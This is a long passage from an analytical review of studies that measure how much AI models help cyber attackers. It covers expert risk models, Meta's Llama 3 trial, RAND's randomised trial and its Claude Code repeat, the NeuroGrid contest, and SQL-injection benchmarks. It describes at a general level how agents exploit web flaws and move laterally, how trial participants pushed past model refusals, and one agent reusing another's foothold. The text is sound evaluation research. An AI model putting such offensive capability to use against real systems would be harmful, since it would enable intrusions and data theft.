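Suppose half of all companies are careless. An attacker always gets into their networks and then moves laterally 40% of the time. The other half are careful, so the attacker gets in 60% of the time but can never move laterally. The averages are still 0.8 for entry and 0.2 for movement, and theft still works half the time. But the chance of success is 0.10, not the 0.08 you get by multiplying the averages, because every successful attack is on a careless company.

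Perfect help with entry now adds nothing, because the attacker could already get into every careless company and can't move laterally in the careful ones the AI opens up. Perfect help with movement still raises the chance of success to 0.40. If companies with one good defence tend to have the other, the simple calculation overstates the value of an SQL injection assistant.

Murray and colleagues partly deal with this by asking for the chance of each step given that the one before it succeeded:

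P(success) = P(entry) × P(movement, given entry) × P(theft, given movement)

This formula is correct even when the steps depend on each other, provided the experts account for how AI help at one step changes the chance of success at the next. In the example, the chance of moving laterally after a successful entry is 0.25 without AI. Perfect help at entry lowers it to 0.20, because a larger share of the networks the attacker enters is well defended. An expert who keeps using 0.25 will overestimate the uplift.

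Lateral movement is particularly hard to estimate because an attacker may have to move several times. If each of three moves independently has a 60% chance of success, the chance of completing all three is 22%. But if the attacker can reuse a method that worked once, the later moves might each have a 90% chance, which raises the overall chance to 49%. Murray and colleagues asked for one number covering every move in the attack, which they acknowledge makes the task harder and may make the estimates worse.

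The chain also changes when an attacker has more than one way in. Suppose an SQL injection would work 30% of the time and a phishing email 60% of the time, independently of each other. An attacker who tries both gets in 72% of the time. If AI doubles the SQL injection's success rate to 60%, the attacker gets in 84% of the time, so a gain of 30 percentage points for the technique raises the overall chance of entry by only 12. In thefts like Cl0p's, the chain has no lateral movement step.

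Murray and colleagues treat each tactic as either working or failing, so even a chain with the right steps leaves out partial success. An intruder can get in clumsily and alert the defenders, which makes every later step harder. They also assume that attackers can get around a model's refusals, and they leave out new defences that companies might adopt in response to AI. Both choices tend to raise the estimated risk.

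### How much weight the estimates can bear

The nine human experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while a quantity has no natural limit. Some also struggled with the task. One gave an estimate three times lower than the rate without AI, which they appeared to have ignored, and another gave the same answer however capable the AI was supposed to be.

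Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts whose answers were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as people who are unsure should. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.80 between experts, with an average of 0.38, so some were probably too confident. Even agreement wouldn't have shown that the experts were right, since all nine could share a mistaken belief about what solving a test task means for a real attack.

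Using simulated experts adds further uncertainty. For the one attack that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower. These gaps multiply, and in places the increase in total risk that the human experts expected was more than ten times as large. The closer agreement on probabilities is mildly reassuring for lateral movement and initial access, but it comes from a single kind of attack and shows only that the simulated experts can imitate human judgement.

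The estimated risk rose with the AI of October 2025 in seven of the nine models and fell in the other two, top-level espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts said that AI tools might mislead such attackers or slow them down. But the decreases may also come from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. They gave much narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which can lower an average even when the best guess goes up.

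For example, suppose the best guess without AI is 10 attackers, with a possible range from 4 to 100. Murray and colleagues' formula for quantities gives a mean of (4 + 4 × 10 + 100) / 6 = 24. If a simulated expert then guesses 12 attackers with AI, in a range from 8 to 22, the mean falls to 13 even though the best guess has risen. Murray and colleagues suspect that this effect explains some of the cases in which AI seemed to make initial access harder.

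Despite these problems, expert judgement can cover cases that experiments can't, such as state spies attacking a government or models that don't exist yet. Experts can also point out which step of an attack is worth testing, and writing down their estimates lets other people see where they disagree. Murray and colleagues say that, for attackers researchers can study, the ideal would be to measure success rates directly, with and without AI.

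## Meta's volunteer trial and other comparisons of people with and without AI

Meta tried to measure success rates directly in 2024, when it released Llama 3 405B, the largest of its Llama 3 models. Wan and colleagues tested whether a chatbot would make beginners or experienced hackers better at attacking computers. The model is long out of date, and the trial is now useful mainly for what we can learn from it about measuring uplift with a few dozen people.

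### The volunteers and their targets

Of the 141 Meta employees who volunteered, 97 were eligible, meaning they worked full time, were in a country where Meta allowed the study, and knew how to use a Linux terminal. The researchers scheduled 85 of them for a session, and 62 finished both parts. Only those 62 are included in the results, which could be misleading if others dropped out because they were struggling.

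The researchers split the volunteers into 31 experts and 31 novices based on their self-reported experience. They chose the experts by looking for professional hacking work, practical hacking contests and specialist certificates, and counted everyone else as a novice. A novice could therefore be a good software engineer who had never attacked a computer.

Each volunteer attacked two practice machines from Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises. They spent an hour on one machine with only the internet and standard tools, then an hour on the other with Llama as well. They typed questions to Llama in a chat window and copied text between it and their terminal. This version of Llama had no safeguards, so refusals can't explain the results.

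The attack had four phases: finding out what services the target was running, identifying a possible way in, using it to run commands, and gaining full control of the machine. None of these phases tested SQL injection or lateral movement. On one machine, the way in was a password left in a backup file. On the other, a printer service exposed an encoded password. The volunteers had to work out which account the password from the backup file would open, which resembles how attackers use stolen passwords in lateral movement. But they had only one target at a time, so they never had to move from one machine to another.

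Wan and colleagues did include both techniques in separate tests of models working alone. One test used a set of small flawed programs that included SQL injection problems, and the other simulated a ransomware attack on a single Windows server, with some lateral movement tasks. These tests had no human participants, so they don't measure how much a model helps a person.

### What the trial found

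The volunteers timed themselves, and the study lead then checked records of their commands to see which phases they had really completed.

| | Novices (31) | Experts (31) |
|---|---|---|
| Phases completed with Llama | 22% more | 6% fewer |
| Average time saved per phase | 9 min 12 s | 1 min 44 s |
| p-value for the difference in completion | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Felt they learned faster with Llama | 22 people | 17 people |
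| Reported less mental effort | 22 people | 13 people |

The 22% increase amounts to only seven more phases, as the novices completed 32 of a possible 124 without Llama and 39 with it. On average, they completed about one of the four phases in each hour, and none took full control of a machine. The time savings cover only people who reached the same phase in both hours.

The p-values mean that, if Llama made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the novices' about a third of the time and one at least as large as the experts' three quarters of the time.

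Most novices nevertheless thought the model had helped. They reported less mental effort, which was the only statistically significant result in the survey. But favourable answers about Llama correlated only weakly with time saved (0.04 to 0.19). Making an attack feel easier could still matter outside the trial if it leads more people to try or to keep going for longer than an hour.

The experts were less enthusiastic. One found the model good at judging possible next steps but poor at identifying a specific exploit. Another was pleased that the AI was "as bad as I am" at this kind of challenge.

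### Why only a large effect would have shown up

In the main part of their paper, Wan and colleagues describe the uplift as negligible. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's general paper on the models, calls it "insignificant". But in the appendix to the trial, the researchers say they can't tell whether the differences came from the AI, chance or bias. This more cautious reading is better because the trial could have missed a substantial benefit.

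Performance varied widely between people, and the number of supervisors, volunteers and Hack The Box accounts limited the size of the trial. Few novices got far enough to provide any information about the later phases. The researchers say they could detect only large effects.

A standard formula gives a rough idea of how large an effect the trial could detect. Given the 71 phases that the novices completed across the two hours, the trial would have had an 80% chance of a statistically significant result only if Llama had raised their completion rate to about 1.9 times normal. If the true figure were 1.5 times, the trial would have had about a 60% chance of missing the effect. The calculation treats each phase as independent, which isn't quite right because one person can complete several.

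The conditions may also have limited how much the model could help. Most Hack The Box users had rated both machines in the easiest three of ten difficulty categories, and an hour is a short time for a beginner to learn from a chatbot. Participants in RAND's later trial had eight hours, according to Sperisen and colleagues. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that uplift might differ on harder machines or with less common kinds of attack.

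### How the fixed order confuses the result

Even a much larger trial with this design would have had trouble isolating Llama's effect, because everyone used Llama in the second hour and randomising the order of the machines couldn't correct for that. The novices completed seven more phases in the second hour than in the first. If practice alone would have led them to complete four more, Llama added only three. If tiredness and time pressure would instead have led them to complete four fewer, Llama added eleven.

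There is some evidence for both possibilities. The break between the two hours lasted only five to ten minutes, so the volunteers were already warmed up when they got the model. But some early sessions ran late, and people with meetings afterwards may have rushed the second challenge. One volunteer let the model finish long answers for the observers' benefit, even though waiting slowed the work. An outage also forced seven experts to do the second part on another day.

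The experts worked in the same order and completed slightly fewer phases in the second hour, which might suggest that practice helped them little. Their results can't be used to correct the novices' results for practice, because novices had more to learn from an hour of hacking.

### Later experiments with novices

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of a fixed order. It studied reverse engineering, here meaning working out what a compiled program does without its source code. The 24 novices and 24 experts each worked on two programs in random order, with AI help on one of them, also chosen at random. They could use several models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

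The participants explained in writing how an attacker could get each program to reveal a protected file. Two researchers scored the explanations from 0 to 8, and the team divided each score by the minutes spent. Novices averaged 0.04 points a minute without AI and 0.07 with it, an increase of about 98% based on the unrounded averages (p = 0.03). This was roughly the experts' rate, which barely changed with AI.

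Novices could score points at twice the rate without twice as many of them solving the problem. Participants chose when to stop, so someone who scored 2 points in 20 minutes would have a higher rate than someone who scored 6 in 90. An attacker usually needs the complete solution and may not mind spending the extra hour.

The model also misled some participants. Three reported a flaw that didn't exist after the model suggested it, and each spent more than three times as long as average on that part of the program. Participants who asked the model to find vulnerabilities more often also tended to score lower. The model's bad suggestions may be the reason, or people who were already stuck may have used that feature more.

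Reverse engineering can help an attacker find flaws in software, but is a different skill from SQL injection or lateral movement. The participants weren't allowed to run the programs they were studying, so the experiment didn't test whether AI helps people react to a live system. The novices also had two years' experience on average, so their results are a poor guide to how complete beginners would do.

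*Script Kiddie Uplift* (Che, Poveda and colleagues, 2026) used tasks that were closer to real attacks. The eight tasks, which covered five MITRE ATT&CK tactics, were ones that a "script kiddie", a low-skilled attacker who picks easy targets, might attempt with few resources. Experts checked that each step was feasible. The study compared novices who had code written by mid-2025 models with novices who had only the internet. Thirty-eight people made 101 attempts.

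Those with the AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 1.71. They completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. If the code made no difference and each task were equally likely to favour either group, they would do better in at least seven tasks about 3.5% of the time.

A second analysis by the same team was less conclusive. It estimated a 59% chance (interval 46% to 72%) that a randomly chosen participant with the code would do better than one without it, where 50% would mean no difference. The analysis used only eight estimates, one per task, each based on about a dozen attempts. Together, the two results are moderate evidence that the code helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

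Che and colleagues also report that weaker participants gained most. Among people who did tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the top performers on average. This fits the pattern in Basque and colleagues' study, but some of the gain may be a statistical artifact. If the researchers identified weak performers by their scores without AI, the group would include people who had just had a bad day and would probably have improved on their next task anyway.

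The average of 0.88 steps combines tasks from five tactics, so it isn't an estimate for SQL injection or lateral movement specifically. It also doesn't show how many more people would finish an attack, since someone who completes an extra step may still not reach the goal.

### A contest with more than a thousand teams

Hack The Box, the company whose machines Meta used, has published a much larger comparison. Its NeuroGrid contest in November 2025 had 36 challenges in nine areas of security and lasted 72 hours. The AI teams used human-supervised agents connected to the contest platform.

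Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* (2026) counts 958 human-only teams and 120 AI teams that attempted at least one challenge. Of the AI teams, 87 (about 73%) solved at least one, compared with 441 (46%) of the human-only teams. With this many teams, a gap that wide is very unlikely to be due to chance.

But the teams chose which contest to enter. 0ca (2025), in *Neurogrid CTF*, describes the AI contest as a separate event with $50,000 in AI credits for the top three teams. diemoeve, in *Neurogrid CTF*, describes entering the human-only event alone, so a "team" there could be one person. People who can set up a hacking agent and want to compete for a prize probably know more about computers than the average contestant, and may also try harder. More than half of the human-only teams solved nothing, and some of them may have looked at one challenge and left.

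The contest also didn't consistently compare people with AI to people without it. 0ca, for example, solved no challenges by hand. He started the agents, watched them and prompted them to try something new when they stopped without a solution. His entry came fifth, with 38 of 45 flags, but that result mostly measures the agents' ability.

Some human-only contestants may also have used AI, which would make the gap look smaller. Hack The Box's *MCP Server options for admins* says organisers can forbid AI, make it optional or admit only people who connect it to the platform. The company acknowledges there that some players already use AI models. Even when AI is forbidden, a contestant can still ask a chatbot on another screen.

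Hack The Box's headline figure is that AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of human teams. The company divided the AI teams' solve rate by the human teams' rate for each challenge, then averaged the ratios. This gives a lot of weight to challenges that almost no human team solved. For example, if AI teams solve one challenge 60% of the time and another 4% of the time, while human teams manage 50% and 1%, the ratios are 1.2 and 4. They average 2.6, although the AI teams' overall solve rate is only about 1.25 times as high. Among NeuroGrid teams that solved at least one challenge, the average solve rate was 27% for AI teams and 16% for human teams, a ratio of 1.7.

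The advantage also shrank among better teams, to 1.69 times in the top 5%. Hack The Box concludes that AI helps weaker players most. That is plausible, but the top 5% of AI teams is only six teams, and the human-only contest may have attracted more beginners. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32.

Accounts of the contest disagree about whether AI teams were faster. Hack The Box says they were 43% faster overall, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* says they were slightly slower on average. Hack The Box used median times, which might explain some of the difference. Both figures cover only teams that solved a challenge, so neither allows a fair comparison of speed. An independent analysis would also be useful because Hack The Box sells security training and uses the results to recommend that companies spend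 money on it.

The company reports results by area, and the AI teams' advantage ranged from 1.68 times in forensics to 5.15 times in secure coding. It gives no separate score for SQL injection or lateral movement. An area's average would be a poor substitute, because an agent may do well on one kind of flaw and badly on another.

Schachner and Wachter (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, made a similar comparison with a single novice, who was one of the paper's two authors. She was a computer science student with about six years' experience operating computer systems but none in hacking contests. She attempted five challenges from Austria's national contest using an AI agent, and the researchers compared her results with survey answers from 29 people who had tried the same challenges. They found that the agent made it easier for her to get started by giving her an overview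 and a structure to follow.

The study can't separate that help from her existing skills, and it had no control group without AI. The researchers reasonably ran no significance tests because she was a single case. Only one of the five challenges involved a web application, and it was easy. The others covered areas such as cryptography and reverse engineering. Only 31% of the people surveyed said they had no experience using AI in their work.

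## The RAND trial and its repeat with coding agents

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned a randomised trial from RAND to measure how much AI helps non-expert attackers. Aguirre and colleagues ran it from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants, more than in Meta's trial and the experiments by Basque, Che and their colleagues combined. The chatbots were also much stronger than Llama 3 405B, but the researchers found only limited evidence that AI helped people complete a whole attack.

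RAND published those results in May 2026. A month later it published a second study, in which a coding agent solved all the same challenges. Sperisen and colleagues concluded that hacking abilities out of reach for non-experts in 2025 were now available to anyone who could install the agent, although no novices took part in the second study.

### What the participants did

The challenges covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They included three attack chains, each taking participants through a complete attack as a series of questions. Half the participants had access to AI, and the rest were in control groups. The results are split between novices and "technical participants", some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

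The AI group used models as chatbots, including o3 and GPT-5 from OpenAI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.1 from Anthropic, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google. Participants had eight hours for the harder challenges. Having a separate AI group avoids the main problem with Meta's trial, in which everyone used AI second.

RAND's summary of the trial describes the control groups only as lacking AI access. It doesn't specify whether they had search engines and standard security tools, so it isn't clear whether the results measure uplift over existing public resources.

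The summary also has no separate scores for SQL injection or lateral movement. Either could have come up, since SQL injection exploits a vulnerability and lateral movement takes place on a network. The published results cover whole chains, so they can't show which of the two techniques AI helped with more.

The summary also doesn't break the results down by model, and an average can obscure a strong model's effect. If equal numbers of people used each of five models, and two models gave an uplift of 30 points while the other three had no effect, the average uplift would be 12 points.

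### Who finished the attack chains

| | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in completion rate with AI, easiest chain | 18 points | 5 points |
| Harder chains | Almost nobody finished, with or without AI | Almost nobody finished, with or without AI |
| Speed with AI, among people who finished a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

Most of the completion results were not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in speed. The summary gives no confidence intervals or underlying completion rates, so readers can't tell how large an effect might still be consistent with the data. In a trial of this size, even an 18-point gain can easily fall short of significance, as the earlier example with 39 people per group showed.

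The evidence is firmer for the harder chains, where the chatbots of 2025 can't have added many percentage points to the completion rate. About 78 people had AI, and if none of them had finished a particular chain, the true completion rate under those conditions would probably be below 4%. A few may have finished, which would raise that limit somewhat. The chatbots could still have made a difference too small for the trial to detect. A rise from 0.1% to 1%, for example, would mean ten times as many successful attackers.

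The trial provides weaker evidence on whether novices gained more than technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that novices' larger gain may be a sign of "skill-levelling", in which AI helps less skilled people most, but they call the evidence limited. The 13-point gap between the two gains is less certain than either gain alone, because chance affects both.

AI raised completion from 30% to 48% among novices and from 60% to 65% among technical participants, so novices gained 13 points more. If each of the four groups had 39 people, the 95% interval for that difference would run from about −17 to +43 points, so the true gain could have been larger in either group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 13 points, the trial would have needed about 430 people in each group, or more than 1,700 in all.

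Technical participants may also have had less room to improve. AI can't raise the completion rate of people who can already finish an easy chain alone. Harder chains should reveal any benefit, but almost no one finished RAND's harder chains. A chain of medium difficulty might have shown more. In Hack The Box's NeuroGrid contest, the AI teams' advantage was largest on medium challenges and smaller on the hardest ones, according to Help Net Security. That contest didn't assign teams at random, but it shows how much a comparison can depend on the choice of tasks.

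### Help with getting started

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, as opposed to "execution" uplift, which would help people at every step. They think AI gave novices some mix of basic skills and motivation to carry on.

This is a plausible reading, but AI's apparently weak help at later steps could partly result from who reached them. Suppose 50 of 100 novices without AI get past the first question, and 40 of those 50, or 80%, answer the second. In a similar group with AI, 75 get past the first question: 50 who would have managed alone and 25 weaker ones who needed the chatbot. If 45 of the stronger people and 10 of the weaker ones then answer the second question, the success rate there is only 73%. AI appears to have made the second question harder, although it helped the stronger people answer it and got 15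 more people through both questions.

Researchers can avoid this mistake by counting everyone who started, or by starting all participants at the later step. The second method would suit lateral movement well. A researcher could give each novice control of one machine and ask them to reach another, so nobody would miss the test by failing to break in.

Giving a third group a good written introduction to the first questions, instead of a chatbot, could also show how much of the onboarding uplift was skill and how much was motivation. If those novices got as far as the AI group, a tutorial could supply the main benefit of AI. If they fell behind, the chatbot's answers to their particular questions probably mattered.

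Onboarding uplift may not mean that chatbots help more with SQL injection than with lateral movement, even though SQL injection often comes early in an attack. The early questions in a chain may be about something else, such as identifying the services that a machine runs. A novice may also get stuck at the start because everything is unfamiliar, whichever technique comes first.

Onboarding uplift could matter even if few people finish. Most people who try an attack and get nowhere presumably give up, but someone who makes early progress may come back the next day. The trial couldn't follow participants that long. Aguirre and colleagues advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers. They also advise AI developers to avoid enabling new attackers while continuing to build advanced cyber capabilities.

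The second recommendation is hard to follow because early questions are often basic, and security students ask many of the same ones. Refusing them all would probably stop some would-be attackers, but it would also turn away many learners and defenders. Requests later in an attack are often easier to recognise as harmful, but by then the model has already given the help that seemed to matter most to RAND's novices.

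### How often the models refused

Half the participants with AI had at least one request refused. Of those, 40% (roughly 16 people, or about a fifth of everyone with AI) needed three or more follow-ups. Aguirre and colleagues say the refusals made participants less efficient.

The trial therefore measured uplift from models with safeguards, unlike Meta's trial, in which Llama had none. The results don't show how much the safeguards reduced uplift. Comparing participants who met refusals with those who didn't would be misleading, because people who got further probably made more requests that a model would refuse. The participants who met refusals might then have better results despite them, which would make the safeguards look ineffective or even helpful to attackers. A fairer test would randomly assign people to the same model with or without safeguards.

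Refusals seem to have slowed many participants, but the summary doesn't include how many gave up because of them. A delay of a few minutes matters little to an attacker with weeks to spend, but if the model kept refusing, they might have to find another one or learn the technique themselves.

### The same challenges with Claude Code

For the repeat, Sperisen and colleagues gave the challenges to Claude Code, running on Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The models solved each challenge in under an hour, and their usage fees for all the challenges totaled less than $20. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when processes hung.

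The models were publicly available. Anthropic had a more capable one, Claude Mythos Preview, but restricted access to it. The result therefore applies to what ordinary customers could use in April 2026.

Almost none of the participants finished the harder chains within the eight-hour limit, so there is no typical human time to compare with the agent's hour. Comparing that hour with the limit would understate the change, because the agent succeeded where almost all participants had failed, at least in the runs that RAND describes.

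The time and cost figures include a run in which the researchers saw one model use progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money. That run didn't start from the same position as the human participants, and a fresh attempt would presumably have been slower and more expensive. But even if the whole set of challenges had cost ten times as much, the total would have been at most $200, which almost any attacker could pay.

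Sperisen and colleagues treat this "piggy-back" attack as a warning that if a company only partly patches a system, or doesn't fully clean up after an intrusion, an agent might find what the previous attacker left and continue from there. It would also be harder for the company to work out who had done what. An agent that can use what it finds on a machine has one of the skills needed for lateral movement. But this was a single observation on a practice target, and the agent may have needed little skill to notice what the other model had left.

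Reliability matters more than the exact cost. RAND's summary reports that the models could solve each challenge but doesn't give the number of attempts or failures. An agent that succeeds once in three attempts is much less reliable than one that succeeds every time, but both can be described as having solved the challenge. By comparison, UK AISI averages the results of five or ten runs per model in its capture-the-flag tests.

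An unreliable agent may still be good enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If each independent attempt has a one-in-three chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 70% after three attempts and 91% after six. But on a real network, where someone may be watching, a failed attempt could end the attack.

An outside test suggests that RAND's result is plausible. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, that used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. Opus 4.6 succeeded half the time on tasks that would take an expert about three hours. A chain that a beginner can't complete in eight hours could easily take an expert three hours or less, because the expert already knows much of what the beginner has to learn.

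### What changed between the two studies

Because the repeat replaced both the models and the chatbot format, RAND's results cover only two of the four possible combinations.

| | Models of 2025 | Models of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Person using a chatbot | Almost nobody finished the harder chains | No result |
| Agent working mostly alone | No result | Solved every challenge |

If an agent running on GPT-5 had also solved everything, the main obstacle in the first study would have been that a person had to carry out each step. If it had failed, the improvement in the models would be the better explanation. The missing combination at the top right, a novice with a much better chatbot, would show whether novices still have trouble turning good advice into action.

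Some evidence suggests that both changes mattered. According to The Decoder, Lyptus estimated that the length of security tasks AI can complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The newest models in RAND's trial were from August 2025, so on that trend, AI could have completed tasks two to three times as long by the time of the repeat, six to eight months later. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* also describes a rapid change. The company, which tests AI models, had previously seen them consistently fail expert-designed challenges, and now finds them substantially better at specific, well-defined tasks.

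But agents were already doing well while RAND's trial was under way. Help Net Security reported that the AI teams at NeuroGrid in November 2025 together solved all but three of the 36 challenges, using models available by then. This doesn't fill the gap in the table, because the contestants weren't novices and the challenges were different. But it suggests that RAND's participants might have got further in 2025 if they had used agents.

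The amount of computing also affects the result. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI coding model, could complete tasks of about 3.1 hours with two million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) and tasks of 10.5 hours with ten million. A chatbot user rarely gets through that much text in a day, but an agent can keep testing ideas without waiting for a person to read each answer.

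A novice attacker can switch to a newer model and an agent at the same time, so RAND's practical conclusion doesn't depend on knowing which change helped more. That knowledge is more useful to an AI company. If most of the improvement comes from the agent, the company could reduce misuse by monitoring or limiting how customers run commands through its coding tools. Restricting only the newest model would help less, because attackers could connect an older one to similar tools.

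### Whether novices really have these abilities

Sperisen and colleagues say that people with no cyber expertise can now solve all the challenges in less than an hour if they can install Claude Code. The researchers tested whether the agent could solve the challenges with little guidance, but not whether novices could get it to do so.

The simple prompts are the best evidence that novices could run the agents themselves. The researchers didn't tell the agents which flaw to look for or which tool to use, so a novice wouldn't need to know this. But the researchers had already run a trial with these challenges, so even without giving hints, they would have been better than a novice at telling whether an agent was making progress or had stopped working. The easiest way to remove this doubt would be to let novices write the prompts and supervise the agents.

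Installation could stop some people. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that non-technical users may find it daunting, but expect the problem to shrink, partly because a chatbot can explain the steps. The student in Schachner and Wachter's study had never used her hacking agent before, and the researchers devoted the first of four phases to introducing her to it and the challenge environment. The study lasted almost a year, but the researchers spent much of that time recording how she learned, so its length is weak evidence of how long a novice would need. She also used a different agent and had years of experience with computer systems.

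A novice would also have to tell whether an attack had worked. Finding the flag proves this in a practice challenge, but on a real network an agent might wrongly report that it had copied a database or reached the right server. Help Net Security describes a similar problem among entry-level security staff, who can produce more with AI without learning to check the output or direct agents on harder problems. An attacker can tolerate more mistakes than an employer can, but a novice who can't tell a real result from a false one may waste a lot of time or stop too early.

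Refusals are another uncertainty. They were common in the first trial, and the summary of the repeat doesn't mention any. A model that helps with a practice challenge may still refuse to help attack a real company. Attackers could also turn to open models, which Lyptus estimated were about 5.7 months behind closed ones, according to The Decoder. If that gap persists, a developer's safeguards delay attackers by about half a year, until they can run a similar model on their own hardware.

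These doubts don't make RAND's conclusion unlikely. Almost no one finished the harder chains without AI, so the agent could provide a large uplift without working for every novice. If only half of novices could get Claude Code running and complete one of those chains, the gain would be close to 50 percentage points.

An effect that large would also be easy to measure. If half of novices with an agent finished a chain and none did without one, a randomised trial with 20 people in each group would have about a 99% chance of producing a significant result. A small trial with agents could settle the central question in a few days, and it is surprising that RAND drew such a strong conclusion about novices without running one.

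### From practice challenges to unpatched systems

Sperisen and colleagues say it is reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". Low-skilled attackers used to depend on code written by better programmers, even for known flaws, but Claude Code can write and run such code on request.

The size of this gain depends on what was already available. If someone has published a working exploit that runs without changes, the agent mainly saves the novice some searching. The agent helps much more when only a written description of the flaw exists, or when the published code fails on a particular target and needs repair.

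A challenge also gives its participants a target they know is vulnerable. A criminal has to find one, though automated internet searches make that easier, and then decide what is worth stealing. RAND's summaries don't measure help with either task. The result is good evidence that agents can cheaply attack systems known to be vulnerable, but weaker evidence about how many real break-ins will follow.

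Some of the advice in the two studies is sound whichever reading is right. Aguirre and colleagues tell companies to keep patching known vulnerabilities, which protects them against agents as well as people with published exploits. The possibility of piggy-back attacks is another reason to finish patching after an incident.

They also want regulators to require AI developers to report how much uplift their models might provide. Paskov and colleagues note that trials with people increasingly inform decisions about AI governance and deployment, but RAND's trial shows how quickly the results can age. It took five months to run, and RAND published it about nine months after the release of the newest models it tested. The repeat came out four weeks later. A regulator who had relied on the first study alone would have had a badly outdated picture of what customers could do.

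Developers could report sooner by running agents on a fixed set of challenges before each release, then testing a small group of novices whenever the agents suddenly do much better. Developers would need comparable tests for this to work, and Aguirre and colleagues call for standard uplift benchmarks and shared data-collection tools. They also say that studies of people working with AI should be a standard part of judging a model's cyber capabilities.

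They also recommend a widely accessible database linking AI misuse to malicious activity. AI companies can see what users ask for, and security companies can see the attacks, but neither usually sees both. Matching the two could show whether people who get help from AI go on to attack anyone, which no trial with volunteers can measure. The database would be hard to build because the companies would have to share sensitive records. Even if a request and an attack matched in time, that wouldn't prove that one led to the other.

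After the repeat, Sperisen and colleagues concluded that capture-the-flag challenges may soon be too easy to tell strong models apart. They recommend tests in which defenders can detect the attacker and respond, but acknowledge that these cost much more and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. They also point out that AI may be helping defenders, which tests of attack alone don't measure.

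## Tests of SQL injection on vulnerable web applications

RAND published no separate results for SQL injection, but other researchers have tested agents on websites vulnerable to it. Most of these tests show which flaws a model can exploit on its own, not how much it would help a human attacker.

### GPT-4 and the early website tests

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, set up isolated websites with 15 vulnerabilities. Each agent had a web browser, a command line, a way to run code, and six public documents about web hacking, two of them on SQL injection. The researchers asked the agent to hack each site without naming the vulnerability. It got five attempts of ten minutes each, and a vulnerability counted as solved if at least one attempt worked.

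GPT-4, the strongest of the ten models, exploited 11 of the 15 flaws (73%) and succeeded in 43% of individual attempts. GPT-3.5 exploited only one, a simple SQL injection, and the eight open models exploited none. Four of the flaws were forms of SQL injection, and GPT-4's results on them varied widely.

| Type of SQL injection | Researchers' difficulty rating | GPT-4's successes in five attempts |
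|---|---|---|
| Simple | Easy | 5 |
| Retrieving data from other tables | Medium | 4 |
| The same, on a site that returns no error messages | Hard | 1 |
| Needing an unusual input | Hard | 0 |

GPT-4 therefore succeeded in half of its SQL injection attempts, but that average is not close to its success rate on any of the four flaws. The rate for each flaw is also only a rough estimate, because it is based on five attempts. Five successes are compatible with a true rate as low as 48%, and zero successes are compatible with a true rate as high as 52%. A gap as wide as the one between the top and bottom rows would still rarely arise by chance (p = 0.008).

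Fang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 did well on the simple flaw because so many explanations of web hacking use it as an example. GPT-4 needed about 44 actions to exploit the medium flaw, compared with six for the simple one, and had to retain the information it gathered about the database along the way.

Recognising a flaw was also much easier than exploiting it. OpenChat 3.5, a small open model, identified the simple SQL injection every time but never exploited it, because it couldn't adjust its attack to the website's responses.

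GPT-4 depended heavily on the documents and detailed instructions the researchers gave it. Its success rate fell to 13% when they removed both, and it exploited none of the hard flaws when they removed only one. The documents were public, but a novice might not have chosen the same ones or known how to instruct the agent.

Fang and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 cost about $10 per successful attack, compared with $80 for a security analyst working by hand. This comparison is fair for flaws that need an analyst, but a free scanner, which automatically tests a site for flaws, is a cheaper way to find a simple SQL injection. The researchers didn't run a scanner. They also tried GPT-4 on about 50 real websites, chosen because they looked old and poorly maintained. It found one vulnerability, which wasn't an SQL injection.

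### Published flaws in real software

Websites made for an experiment may be easier to attack than software that people use. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 published flaws in free, open-source web applications, including mail servers, online shops and add-ons for WordPress, a popular system for running websites. All the flaws had severity scores of at least 9 out of 10. The researchers first exploited each flaw themselves, which took between 5 and 24 hours per flaw, including setup.

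An agent passes a task by achieving any one of eight results. It can:

- make the site unresponsive
- read its files
- create a file on the server
- read the database
- change the database
- log in as an administrator
- give an ordinary user more privileges
- make the server contact a forbidden address

SQL injection can lead to several of these results, but an agent can achieve most of them in other ways. CVE-Bench scores therefore measure how well agents exploit web flaws in general, not SQL injection in particular.

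Zhu and colleagues tested agents under two conditions. In the "zero-day" condition, the agent had to find a flaw on its own. In the "one-day" condition, it was given the flaw's short description from the US government's public vulnerability database. Attackers can read that description too, so this condition tests whether a model can turn public information into a working attack.

The agents ran on GPT-4o, and even the best result with five attempts left at least three quarters of the tasks unsolved. Zhu and colleagues report that result inconsistently. Their introduction gives a 13% success rate with the description, while their results section gives 13% without it and 25% with it.

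The agent did not always need the description to succeed. For a payroll program, the description pointed to an SQL injection on one page, but the agent got in through a simpler one in the login form. Software with one published flaw may well have others, and an agent that tries the obvious places will sometimes find them.

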